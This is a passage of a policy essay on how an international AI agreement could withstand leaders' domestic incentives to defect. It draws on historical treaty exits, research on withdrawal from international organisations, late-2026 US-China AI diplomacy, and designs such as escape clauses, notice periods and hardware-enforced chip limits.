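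Four days later Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Taken at face value, this agreement is broader than Xi's understanding with Biden, which concerned nuclear decisions. But neither government has an obvious way to check whether a person in the other's armed forces really made a decision.

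On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. The day before, he had told the summit's leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he objects to international institutions but not to a deal with one rival. They still mark a change from September, when he said that a good president was a sufficient guardrail.

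Domestic politics may help explain the change. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterms, and Trump was under pressure over a growing number of technology outages, which led him to replace the White House's cyber director. A leader who sees political benefits in restraint may agree to more than before, but may also lose interest once the pressure passes. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Such an understanding may count for little once a president leaves office, as the Iran nuclear deal showed.

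The United States and China continued to compete during the diplomacy. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing objected. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI would not affect the rivalry and that American companies had to keep their technological lead.

The companies' accord moved faster. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories, and the White House published dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports these commitments:

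| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models in critical areas and prevent unexpected access to other systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

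The accord's dates make it easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The content of the audits is much less certain. Each company will hire its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a paying client. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they will have no agreed minimum to measure the controls against. The board committees may meet to review compliance on the day those standards are due.

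## What the cases share, and what larger samples show

The retreats on AI safety are too recent for anyone to measure their harm. The five older ruptures are mostly over, and they look less alike than one might expect.

| Case | Who acted | Gain at home | Warning | When harm began | Who bore it | Did others follow? | Did the arrangement survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1931 | Chancellor Brüning | Support for his decree and cabinet | From the head of the central bank | About ten days before the declaration | Germans, then Hungary, Romania and Britain | No, though Britain left gold under pressure | Reparations ended in 1932 |
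| United States, 1933 | President Roosevelt | Higher farm prices | From advisers and delegates | Within days | Countries still on gold | Governments dropped the tariff truce by November | The gold bloc lasted until 1936 |
| Greece, 2015 | Prime Minister Tsipras | Party unity and a mandate | From the central bank, in writing | Months before the vote | Mainly Greeks | No | Yes |
| United States, 2018 | President Trump | A campaign promise kept | From cabinet members and allies | About a year later | Iranians, and governments that relied on inspections | Iran exceeded limits from July 2019 | In name, until 2025 |
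| Banks, 2024–2025 | Six American banks | State business and official favour | From the collapse of the insurers' group | Within weeks | The remaining members | Canadian, Japanese and some European banks | No |
| AI, 2025–2026 | The US and British governments; Anthropic | Support from party and industry; freedom to keep up with rivals | Little on record | Too early to say | Unknown | Unclear | Yes, but most of it binds nobody |

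The German declaration and the American exit of 2018 are the clearest defections, and most of the others were refusals or permitted exits.

### Harm before any broken promise

In Germany and Greece the damage began before the government had missed a payment. Depositors and lenders act on what they expect, so talk was enough to start a run. A Greek saver who saw a 20 percent chance that his euros would be converted into a currency worth 40 percent less had an expected loss of 8 percent if he left them in the bank, and withdrawing them cost him almost nothing.

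The Iran deal broke down much more slowly, because nobody could withdraw anything from it overnight. The banks' alliance lost members within weeks, but their departure did little measurable harm to the climate.

Leaders find it easier to risk harm that develops slowly. Brüning was out of office within a year of his declaration. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent while Biden was president, and Trump won the next election.

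Imitation was rarer than people feared at the time. Of the six cases, only the one involving the banks prompted a series of imitators. Iran exceeded the deal's limits after the American exit, but it did so in retaliation, as the injured party. No other eurozone country held a referendum on its creditors' terms. Six cases can suggest patterns like these but are too few to show how common the patterns are.

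### Almost five hundred exits

For a study published in 2019, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas collected about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and tested which features of the country, the organisation and world politics were associated with withdrawal. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and when others were leaving too. Levels of democracy in the country and the organisation came next, and nationalism was not the key driver.

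Exits are very rare. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* treats each year of a country's membership in an organisation as one observation, and has between about 150,000 and 420,000 observations, depending on the model. Two hundred exits in 420,000 membership-years is about one in 2,100.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have since extended their data back to 1914. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) covers 488 exits. About a fifth are suspensions, in which the other members push a country out. The other 387 are withdrawals, which averaged three to four a year up to 2022, and the rate has not risen. Peaks came around the Second World War, early in the Cold War and in 1979, after the Iranian revolution.

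On their account, leaving is usually a hard bargaining tactic. A dissatisfied government first argues, votes and withholds money, and then threatens to leave. About 90 percent of threats do not end in withdrawal, and roughly half of the countries that do leave come back. In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. He won lower costs for American mail and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. Countries whose power is declining are more likely to leave, because they will have less to bargain with later. Tsipras similarly described his referendum as a way to get a better offer.

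These figures are only indirectly relevant to the six cases. The dataset covers formal organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, and no state left such an organisation in any of the cases. Most of the departures it records required written notice and a wait of six months to a year, unlike a chancellor's declaration on a Saturday.

The two authors have also changed their account of contagion. In 2019 they listed it among the main factors, but in their 2026 brief they wrote that one exit does not usually prompt another unless a powerful state goes first. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017. Both statements can be true if most exits are isolated and a few come in clusters. But members may also leave in a cluster because they share a grievance, as when the International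 Whaling Commission changed its quotas and later banned commercial whaling. For the same reason, it is uncertain whether contagion explains the case of the banks.

### Nationalism is not the same as domestic gain

The 2019 finding concerns nationalism in government, so it does not contradict the idea that leaders defect for approval at home. Brüning belonged to a Catholic party of the centre, Tsipras led a party of the left, and the American banks had little or no ideology, so a measure of nationalism would miss all three. Yet each was responding to people whose support or goodwill they needed.

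Moreover, withdrawals are rare even though nationalist governments are common. Most nationalists evidently decide that leaving isn't worthwhile, or find that they can win domestic support by complaining instead. The finding counts against the popular claim that rising nationalism explains withdrawals in general, but it leaves open whether domestic politics explains particular ones.

Answering that requires looking inside the government making the decision, as David Weyrauch does in *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* for democracies between 1965 and 2014. He assumes that a country has a reason to leave an organisation when its votes in the UN General Assembly put it more than one standard deviation from the other members' average. He uses election manifestos to measure how far apart the parties of the ministers for foreign and economic affairs stood on international cooperation.

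Coalitions left no more or less often than single-party governments, and the number of parties made no significant difference, but disagreement among the key ministers did. It made an exit less likely when the country had a reason to leave, presumably because one side could block it, and more likely when the country had no such reason. Weyrauch suggests that a party with extreme views can sometimes get its partners to accept a withdrawal they care little about.

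This result comes closest, of those from large samples, to defection for domestic gain, since the exit would win a coalition partner's loyalty. But it is fragile, because the effect is not significant when Weyrauch measures disagreement among all the coalition parties, and because UN votes are a rough guide to whether a country dislikes a particular body, such as a fisheries commission. The data also do not show whether the exits made any government more secure.

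### Does announcing an exit win votes?

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, tested the electoral reward directly, with four survey experiments in the United States during Trump's first term. In two of them, people chose between invented candidates whose policies and personal traits varied. This let the researchers separate the effect of proposing to leave an organisation from the effect of everything else about the candidate. In the other two, people read about a withdrawal, and the researchers varied whether the text justified it as serving the national interest.

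Candidates who proposed leaving an imperfect organisation tended to gain support among Republicans and lose it among Democrats. The national-interest argument increased support for leaving, mostly among independents. A large share of the public still preferred to stay, even when the organisation had obvious faults.

Opposite reactions from voters in different parties can cancel out. If an announcement wins a candidate 5 percent of Republicans and loses him 5 percent of Democrats, and the two groups are equal in size, he gains nothing in a general election but gains 5 percent in a Republican primary. The political gain is therefore largest for a leader who mainly needs support from his own side, as Trump did when he had to show his supporters that he was keeping his promises.

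The experiments probably overstate the effect on a real election, because they draw people's attention to a subject they seldom think about. The researchers also count almost as many American withdrawals under Democratic presidents as under Republican ones since the Second World War. If winning over Republican voters were the main reason for these withdrawals, Republican presidents should account for a much larger share of them.

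Leaders can also change what voters want. According to Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, evidence from the United States and Argentina suggests that signs of a coming withdrawal weaken support for the Paris climate agreement, especially among the leader's own supporters. *Angry Rhetoric*, by Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo, reports survey experiments in which an aggressive tone lowered support for the World Trade Organization whatever the content of the complaint. So when a president says he is leaving an agreement because his voters demanded it, his own statements may have led them to want it.

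### Does an exit kill the organisation?

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examines whether withdrawals are fatal, using data on 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014. Of these, 136 died, meaning that they closed their secretariat, held no full meeting for ten years or fell below three members. Organisations that merged or had a successor did not count as dead. The paper uses a survival model, which estimates how the risk of death in a given year changes after an exit, and allows for region, size, purpose and the world wars.

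Their coefficients convert into the following risks, relative to an organisation that had no such exit the year before.

| Who left | Relative risk of death | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6 |
| A founding member | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 |
| An economically powerful member | Near zero | Not meaningful |

The paper concludes that withdrawals do not, on average, hasten an organisation's death. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The range in the first row includes both a risk less than half as high and a risk six times as high. The data contain only 252 organisation-years with a withdrawal, and the average risk of death was 0.7 percent a year, so about two deaths would be expected in the years that followed even if withdrawals had no effect. That is too few to detect a moderate effect, although the paper reports mostly similar results over longer periods.

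The estimate for powerful members is so extreme that almost certainly no organisation died in the year after one left, so the case histories are more useful. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, all of which survived, and it later rejoined six. When it left UNIDO in the 1990s, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget, cut its staff and reformed itself well enough to persuade Britain and Germany to stay, although Britain later left.

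A founder's exit seems to matter more than another member's, but it may be a result of the arrangement's decline rather than a cause. Members left the Warsaw Pact because the Cold War was ending, and the Pact would have collapsed anyway. HSBC and other founders left the banks' alliance before it closed, and a change in politics may also have caused both the departures and the collapse there.

### What other members remember

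A country that leaves a shared arrangement may suffer for it even if the arrangement survives. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, examined 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. He identified 222 cases where one country was the first to leave a treaty while the others stayed bound. He then counted how often, before and after the exit, other countries joined treaties that the leaver already belonged to. For comparison, he matched the members of the abandoned treaty with similar countries outside it.

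Over seven years, the members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the leaver than the outsiders did. For an average treaty with 25 remaining members, this means about 339 new ratifications instead of 368. The gap peaked at 9.8 percent in the fourth year.

The outsiders did not change their behaviour, although they also knew about the exit. Schmidt infers that leaving damages relations with the remaining members more than it damages a country's general reputation for reliability. Reactions to the American exit from the Iran deal fit this inference. The other members expressed disappointment that the United States had not met its obligations, while Australia's prime minister said he regretted the decision but noted that Trump had long promised it.

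Many of the 222 exits in the average were from treaties of no political importance, and Schmidt finds larger effects after prominent exits. The UN's records also omit governments that stop complying without giving notice, which may anger partners more than a formal exit does.

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, found other costs. Firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade a country after it leaves an organisation, and the country is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. But *Exit from International Organizations* also reports that leaving an economic organisation did limited material damage on average.

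None of this would worry a leader facing an election. The 8 percent shortfall in treaties joined is spread over seven years and several governments, and hardly any voter would notice it.

### Retaliation against the tariff of 1930

Trading partners can retaliate much faster. In June 1930, President Hoover signed the Smoot-Hawley Act, which raised American tariffs on a wide range of imports. He had promised farmers protection during the 1928 campaign, and other industries then lobbied Congress for increases of their own. More than a thousand economists had urged him to veto the bill. The Act served domestic groups at foreigners' expense, although it didn't break any general agreement on tariffs, because none existed. Economic historians have measured trading partners' response in detail.

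Kris Mitchener, Kevin O'Rourke and Kirsten Wandschneider assembled quarterly trade figures for 99 countries. They estimate that American exports to countries that retaliated fell by roughly 30 percent as a result, and exports to countries that had only protested fell by roughly a fifth. Exports of America's most important products fell most in the retaliating markets. By choosing such products, governments could apparently single out the United States without openly breaking their promise to treat trading partners alike.

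Canada raised duties on American goods in May 1930, before Hoover had signed the bill. Its government still lost the July election to Conservatives who promised higher tariffs and soon delivered them. Retaliation can also bring political gains at home, which makes the threat more believable, since a government may retaliate even if doing so hurts its own country. But it also makes a trade war harder to stop. The United States did not start to negotiate its tariffs down until 1934, under a different president and a Congress controlled by the other party.

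### The Paris Agreement without the United States

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for greenhouse-gas emissions. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. Under the agreement's rules, members could not give notice until November 2019 and then had to wait a year, so the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Biden won and applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the first absence ended after 107 days. Trump ordered a second exit in January 2025. This time only the one-year wait applied, and the United States left again on 27 January 2026.

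When the first notice was submitted, the news site Vox wrote that the agreement was "at risk of falling apart". An early draft of the survival study, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, quotes this line as typical of such fears. No other member had left by the time the second exit took effect. Schmidt notes that the chair of the group of least developed countries called the first exit a betrayal, and that other members responded by reaffirming their commitments.

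The agreement survived partly because it demands little of its members. A government that misses its target faces no penalty, and most members missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets. The agreement's survival is therefore little guide to how much it has reduced emissions, or to how a stricter agreement would fare if its richest member left.

The United States may find it harder to return to the Paris Agreement next time. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, including the 1992 UN climate convention. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. American lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would require a new Senate vote.

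### The defections that did not happen

Nearly all this evidence comes from cases where a leader broke an agreement or at least threatened to. Leaders who felt the same pressure but kept the rules usually leave no record of it, because few politicians announce that they considered breaking an agreement and decided against it. Carter's decision to keep his promise on oil prices is well known mainly because Putnam reconstructed it.

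Reasoning from famous cases can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 leaders could gain at home by defecting, and advisers warn all of them against it. Eighty take the advice. Of the 20 who defect, five cause a disaster, and historians write only about those five. Their readers will conclude that leaders ignore warnings and that defection ends badly, even though 80 of the 100 leaders listened and 15 of the 20 defections did limited harm.

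In the large samples, selection biases the estimates in the other direction. Governments mostly leave when they expect to lose little by leaving, so the average loss from actual exits understates what a typical member would lose. Schmidt's 7.9 percent describes countries that left, and it would be a poor forecast for one that has stayed because it has more to lose.

Threats to leave identify some of the leaders who were tempted, but many threats are bluffs. A better sample would select for the temptation to leave. It might include every election in which a major party campaigned against an international agreement, whether or not the winner then left. Weyrauch's data come closest because they include all the years in which a member stayed, but they do not record whether anyone at home was calling for it to leave.

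## How an AI agreement could withstand domestic pressure to defect

No government has yet accepted a binding limit on how powerful an AI system may be, so ideas for protecting such a limit come from older treaties, simple models and draft texts. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants to halt the race to AI far more capable than people. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power used to train an AI system and track the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

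### Why AI is a harder case

Retaliation deters a member from defecting only if that member will still need the others afterwards. In the basic game, a member that defects alone gets 5 for a year and then 1 a year, because its partner stops cooperating. If a year's head start instead wins the race for good, the winner gets 5 every year and the loser gets 0, so a leader gains by defecting even with no election to win. A leader who cares more about the future has even more reason to defect, because the lead is permanent.

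Nobody knows whether an advantage of a few months in AI could be decisive. Rivals may catch up quickly, or the race may end in a disaster that leaves no winner. But a leader who believes it could be decisive will act on that belief.

A fixed limit on training also permits more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and monitor those above 10^22. But the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for five years would then allow models as capable as those that take 243 times the cap to train today. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, a measure they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

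A few companies hold much of the information needed to check compliance. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) points out that companies refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access to their technology. A company that wants its government to leave an agreement can claim that foreign rivals are cheating, and few outsiders could tell whether the claim is true.

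### Escape clauses at a price

An escape clause lets a member temporarily suspend an obligation if it accepts a penalty. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke argued in the 1990s that trade agreements work better with moderate penalties, high enough that governments comply in ordinary years but low enough that a government under intense pressure at home will accept the penalty and stay in the agreement. In 2001 Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled governments that cannot foresee such pressure, and found that an escape clause makes agreements easier to reach.

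The fee also removes the need to judge whether a leader's claim of domestic pressure is true, because a leader who is bluffing loses by paying it. Suppose the leader whose weight on the future, w, is 0.665 must pay his partner a fee of 3 to use the clause. In an ordinary year, using it brings him 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 he gets by keeping the rules. In a year when breaking the rules brings him a further 4 at home, using the clause brings him 9 − 3 = 6, so he uses it. The fee gives his partner, who would otherwise get 0 that year, the same 3 as cooperation.

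He pays the fee because defecting openly would end cooperation, and he would lose 2w/(1 − w), or about 3.97. The table gives the total value of each choice to him, assuming all later years are ordinary.

| | Keep the rules | Use the clause | Defect openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Year with a domestic prize of 4 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

The fee has to be between 2 and 3.97. If it were lower, the leader would use the clause every year, and if it were higher, he would rather defect openly. A less patient leader, with w below 0.6, would refuse to pay a fee of 3. If w is below 0.5, no fee works.

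World trade rules contain a clause of this kind, which lets a government raise tariffs temporarily when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. President George W. Bush used it in March 2002 to protect American steelmakers. The World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs, the European Union threatened to retaliate, and Bush lifted them in December 2003. The United States had suspended one obligation and then resumed it without leaving the system. But foreign steelmakers bore the cost of the tariffs for 21 months, so Bush faced a smaller penalty for using the clause than he should have under the theory.

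The clause fails if one year's defection wins the race. After paying the fee of 3, the leader would keep 2 that year and then collect 5 a year. Even without a domestic prize, this is worth about 11.9 to him, compared with 9.0 for keeping the rules. He probably wouldn't pay the fee either, since not paying would only end a cooperation he no longer needs.

An AI agreement could offer an escape clause only for obligations, such as deadlines for publishing risk reports, that a member can suspend without gaining a lasting lead. Limits on training would not qualify, because a government that returned to the agreement after a year would still have the model it trained in the meantime.

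### How long a member should wait before leaving

A notice period delays any competitive gain from leaving and gives the other members time to offer concessions, as they did when the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union. It may also give voters time to choose another leader, as Americans did before their first exit from the Paris Agreement took effect. But it does little to reduce the domestic political gain, because leaders get that when they announce the exit.

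Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal from a cap on training. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and members should be free to speed up before the outsider is ready. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

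Scher and colleagues require 12 months before a country can leave because they worry that if one left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. During the year, the departing government would have to help inspectors certify that it would be unable to build dangerous AI. It would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. After it left, the other members could still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

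Although a short notice period for withdrawal protects members from an outsider, a longer one is better against domestic pressure because it protects them from each other. The United States elects a president every 48 months, so a 12-month notice period would include an election for a quarter of the dates on which a president might announce an exit, compared with a twelfth for a four-month period.

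Governments determined to leave usually wait out the notice period. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but changed its mind before the period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and the UN sanctions that followed did not stop its weapons programme.

The continuing restrictions in the draft make an exit less dangerous, but they give a government little reason to leave lawfully. A government that must surrender its chips to leave lawfully can keep them by staying in name and cheating, or by repudiating the whole agreement. Scher and colleagues also discuss stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. The two governments would have to install these while they still trusted each other, and a candidate for office could easily campaign against a foreign rival's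 power to turn off the country's computers.

Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Governments have disagreed about whether earlier treaty withdrawals were legitimate, and many still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### When the limits should end

A treaty can also expire on a fixed date unless its members renew it, or it can relax its limits once they meet certain conditions. Finke examined eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole treaty, so negotiators of an AI agreement would have little to copy.

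The paper grades seven possible approaches on accuracy, verifiability, respect for national sovereignty and success in earlier treaties. An accurate condition reflects the true level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it without reducing that risk. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether members have met it.

| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
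| No condition for relaxing limits | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

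These grades are one researcher's judgment. Experts do not agree on how to measure progress in safety, which is the condition that matters most. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions. If the members cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

If an agreement has a fixed expiry date, companies that expect the limits to lapse will prepare to race once they do, and the agreement's opponents will know when to lobby. Members also have less to lose by defecting near the end. In the basic game, the leader with a w of 0.665 gains 2 by defecting in an ordinary final year and risks losing later cooperation worth 3.97. He will keep the rules only if he thinks the chance of a lasting renewal is at least about 50 percent.

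New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ran out, and the treaty has now expired.

Scher and colleagues give their agreement unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. But a pause might become harder to police long before the first review, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which presents an economic model of a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it.

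In the model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. That is twice its original lag, because it makes much of its early progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. If it restarts after a year of compliance, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The visible gap between the countries is still the same after two years, but the leader has less than half as long to detect the cheating and respond.

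Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter the follower from cheating. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time. Cheating that is caught in time leads to a race, so if p is the chance of catching it, cheating is worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p). This is no better than complying once p reaches about 32 percent. Achieving that chance within 5.7 months takes about twice as much monitoring as achieving it within 12 months. Each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, so at some point monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to it. Under the model's main assumptions, this happens after 18.9 months.

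| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

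The exact numbers of months mean little because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. The model also assumes that falling behind during the pause does lasting harm, but in the main example, a leader overtaken during a 36-month pause would still be the first to develop AI better than top human experts. The finding that monitoring has to improve as chips accumulate is more robust. An agreement with a five-year term or a review every three years would adapt too slowly unless inspectors could tighten their methods in between.

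The model covers secret cheating, but a leader who defects to win approval at home announces it. If the other country ends its own pause immediately, both countries race and each gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5. Open defection is therefore worthwhile only if the domestic gain exceeds 1.5, however long the pause has lasted. The shrinking response time matters more when a government conceals a programme, for example to help a favoured company.

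### Inspection or locked chips

Governments could also build the limits into the chips. In *Part III* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a small processor sealed in a tamper-resistant case with each AI chip. The processor could prove to inspectors what the chip has been doing or stop it from running forbidden computations.

An AI agreement could be based on verification or on a ruleset. Under verification, AI chips report what they do, and governments retaliate against a violator. Under a ruleset, the chips enforce the limits and accept new rules only if all or most member governments have cryptographically signed them.

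A ruleset enforced by devices on chips looks better protected against domestic pressure. A new president could denounce the agreement, but the devices would still enforce the rules on the country's existing chips. Making new chips without the devices would take time, during which other governments could react.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that the first government to defect usually gains less under verification than under locks on chips. A government that secretly finds a way around the locks can train whatever it likes while its rivals' chips remain locked. Under verification, the other governments can abandon the limits as soon as they detect the violation.

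In their simple model, cooperation is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, defecting is worth

U × (1 − d) × p.

They consider a U of 1.5 and a d of 10 percent plausible. Defection is then the better choice only if p is above 0.74, and quick detection should keep p much closer to 0.5. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.56, so the result depends heavily on how much a government wants to dominate.

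The model also omits domestic gains. For the leader with a w of 0.665, permanent cooperation is worth about 9 and the domestic prize is 4, or roughly 0.45 on Aarne and Petrie's scale. Defecting is then worth 1.35p + 0.45, which exceeds 1 when p is above 0.41, so he would defect even if moving first gave him no advantage in the race. Combining two simple models is rough, but it suggests that faster detection alone would not stop a leader from defecting if he expects a large reward at home.

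Aarne and Petrie consider rulesets safer in only one case, where a government could win a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules and retaliation would come too late. In April 2025 they did not find such a case particularly plausible.

Both kinds of agreement depend on the devices being sound. If a government secretly altered 1,000 devices and inspectors took apart one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that had been altered. Older chips without the device would remain in use for years, so governments would need to track those too.

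The draft agreement relies mainly on inspections, which the United States and China could each block on their own territory. A member must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the executive council has approved the search by consensus, and these two countries would be the council's first members. The draft partly compensates for this by allowing both countries to gather their own intelligence and by promising asylum to whistleblowers, who may be the best source on what a secretive company is doing.

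Members that abandon their other commitments may also end inspections, as Iran did with the access it had granted under the nuclear deal. A separate monitoring treaty that stayed in force when the limits lapsed would reduce this risk, as Iran's older safeguards agreement did for a time.

### Supporters at home

The most direct protection is to make defection less rewarding at home. In the basic game, the leader with a w of 0.665 breaks the rules for a prize of 4 but would keep them if the prize were below about 2. Defenders of the agreement can therefore keep him in it by reducing his expected gain by about half, even if opponents outnumber them.

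National legislation can help if it makes staying in the agreement the default. American law did the opposite with the Iran deal by requiring the president to endorse it every 90 days. If a law wrote the AI agreement's limits into domestic regulation and required a vote of Congress to leave, a president who wanted to withdraw would first need a majority. The president could still refuse to enforce the limits, and a party that controlled Congress could repeal them, so a law supported by only one party would offer limited protection.

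Support from both parties matters more than the agreement's legal form, because it lowers the risk of withdrawal at every later election. Negotiators can seek this support by consulting the opposition before they sign, though they may have to give up some of the terms they want.

Some companies and workers would also have reasons to defend an agreement. The draft permits specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, so companies that sell it would lose little. A government could exempt compliant companies from antitrust suits, a protection the banks in the climate alliance lacked. For researchers who lose their work, Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful employment.

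Some AI executives might welcome a common limit. Finke notes that in early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favoured slower development but doubted an international agreement was feasible. Polls suggest that many Americans and Britons would support limits. But people who approve of a policy in a poll may not base their vote on it, and limits would hurt a few rich companies most, which can afford to lobby for years.

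The evidence that domestic supporters can save an agreement is weaker than the theory. The EU's disclosure rules for banks outlasted the banks' climate alliance, but that is little evidence that a country would keep a law that stops it from building AI systems its rivals may be building.

Supporters can also keep an agreement in place for too long. A leading developer might profit from a cap that prevents smaller rivals from catching up, which would give it a reason to claim that the danger had not passed.

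### Objections to binding AI treaties

Some critics think any such treaty would weaken the United States. McBride and Thierer argue that the country with the strongest AI industry would be foolish to restrict itself, because governments cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. They expect authoritarian governments to ignore the limits and use the time to catch up. They also think checking compliance would require access to models, data and code that neither companies nor governments would grant.

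Their view has some historical support. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. But their claim that safety agreements will never bind illiberal states is too strong, because Iran kept to the main terms of the nuclear deal longer than the United States did.

Their objection about access is stronger. The draft concentrates on chips because counting them and measuring their use reveals less about a company than reading its code. But as algorithms improve, chip counts become a less reliable measure of what a developer can do, and checking for secret research on algorithms is much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create powers that governments could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because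 they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower can reasonably reject the agreement.

Other critics doubt that China's domestic incentives would let it comply. Its regulators answer to the Communist Party and lack the independence that many Western proposals assume. Local officials gain from growth and prestige, so they may protect a successful AI company in their region. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. China also depends on foreign technology for the most advanced chips, and would have less to lose by defecting once it could make enough at home.

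China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent, because international inspectors work there alongside state agencies that are competent but not independent. An AI agreement could rely on central supervision and outside checks, without requiring Chinese regulators to defy the Party. American companies also have powerful allies in government, so negotiators should plan for evasion in both countries.

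Another objection is that an agreement designed to be hard to leave may lock in a bad rule, and the gold standard shows how harmful that can be. Under the draft agreement, the United States or China could block any amendment. In a ruleset-based system, a government could withhold its signature from an update that everyone else thought necessary. Finke adds that a government with too little freedom under an agreement becomes more likely to violate it.

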